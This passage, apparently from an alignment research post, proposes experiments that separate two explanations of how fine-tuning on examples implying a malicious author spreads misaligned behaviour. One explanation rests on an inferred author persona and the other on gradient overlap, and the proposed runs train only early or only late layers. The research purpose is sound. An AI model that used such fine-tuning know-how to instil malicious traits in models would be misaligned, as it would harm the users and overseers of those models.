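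Sets of examples for which the two accounts predict different results would be the hardest to build. If a model represents malicious authors similarly across topics, nearly all examples that suggest malice will also have high gradient overlap. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by training two models on the same malicious examples, updating only early layers in one and only late layers in the other, after checking that the overlap differs. Repeating both runs with examples that suggest a decent author, and whose answers are as probable as the malicious ones, would cover the remaining combinations of suggested author and overlap.
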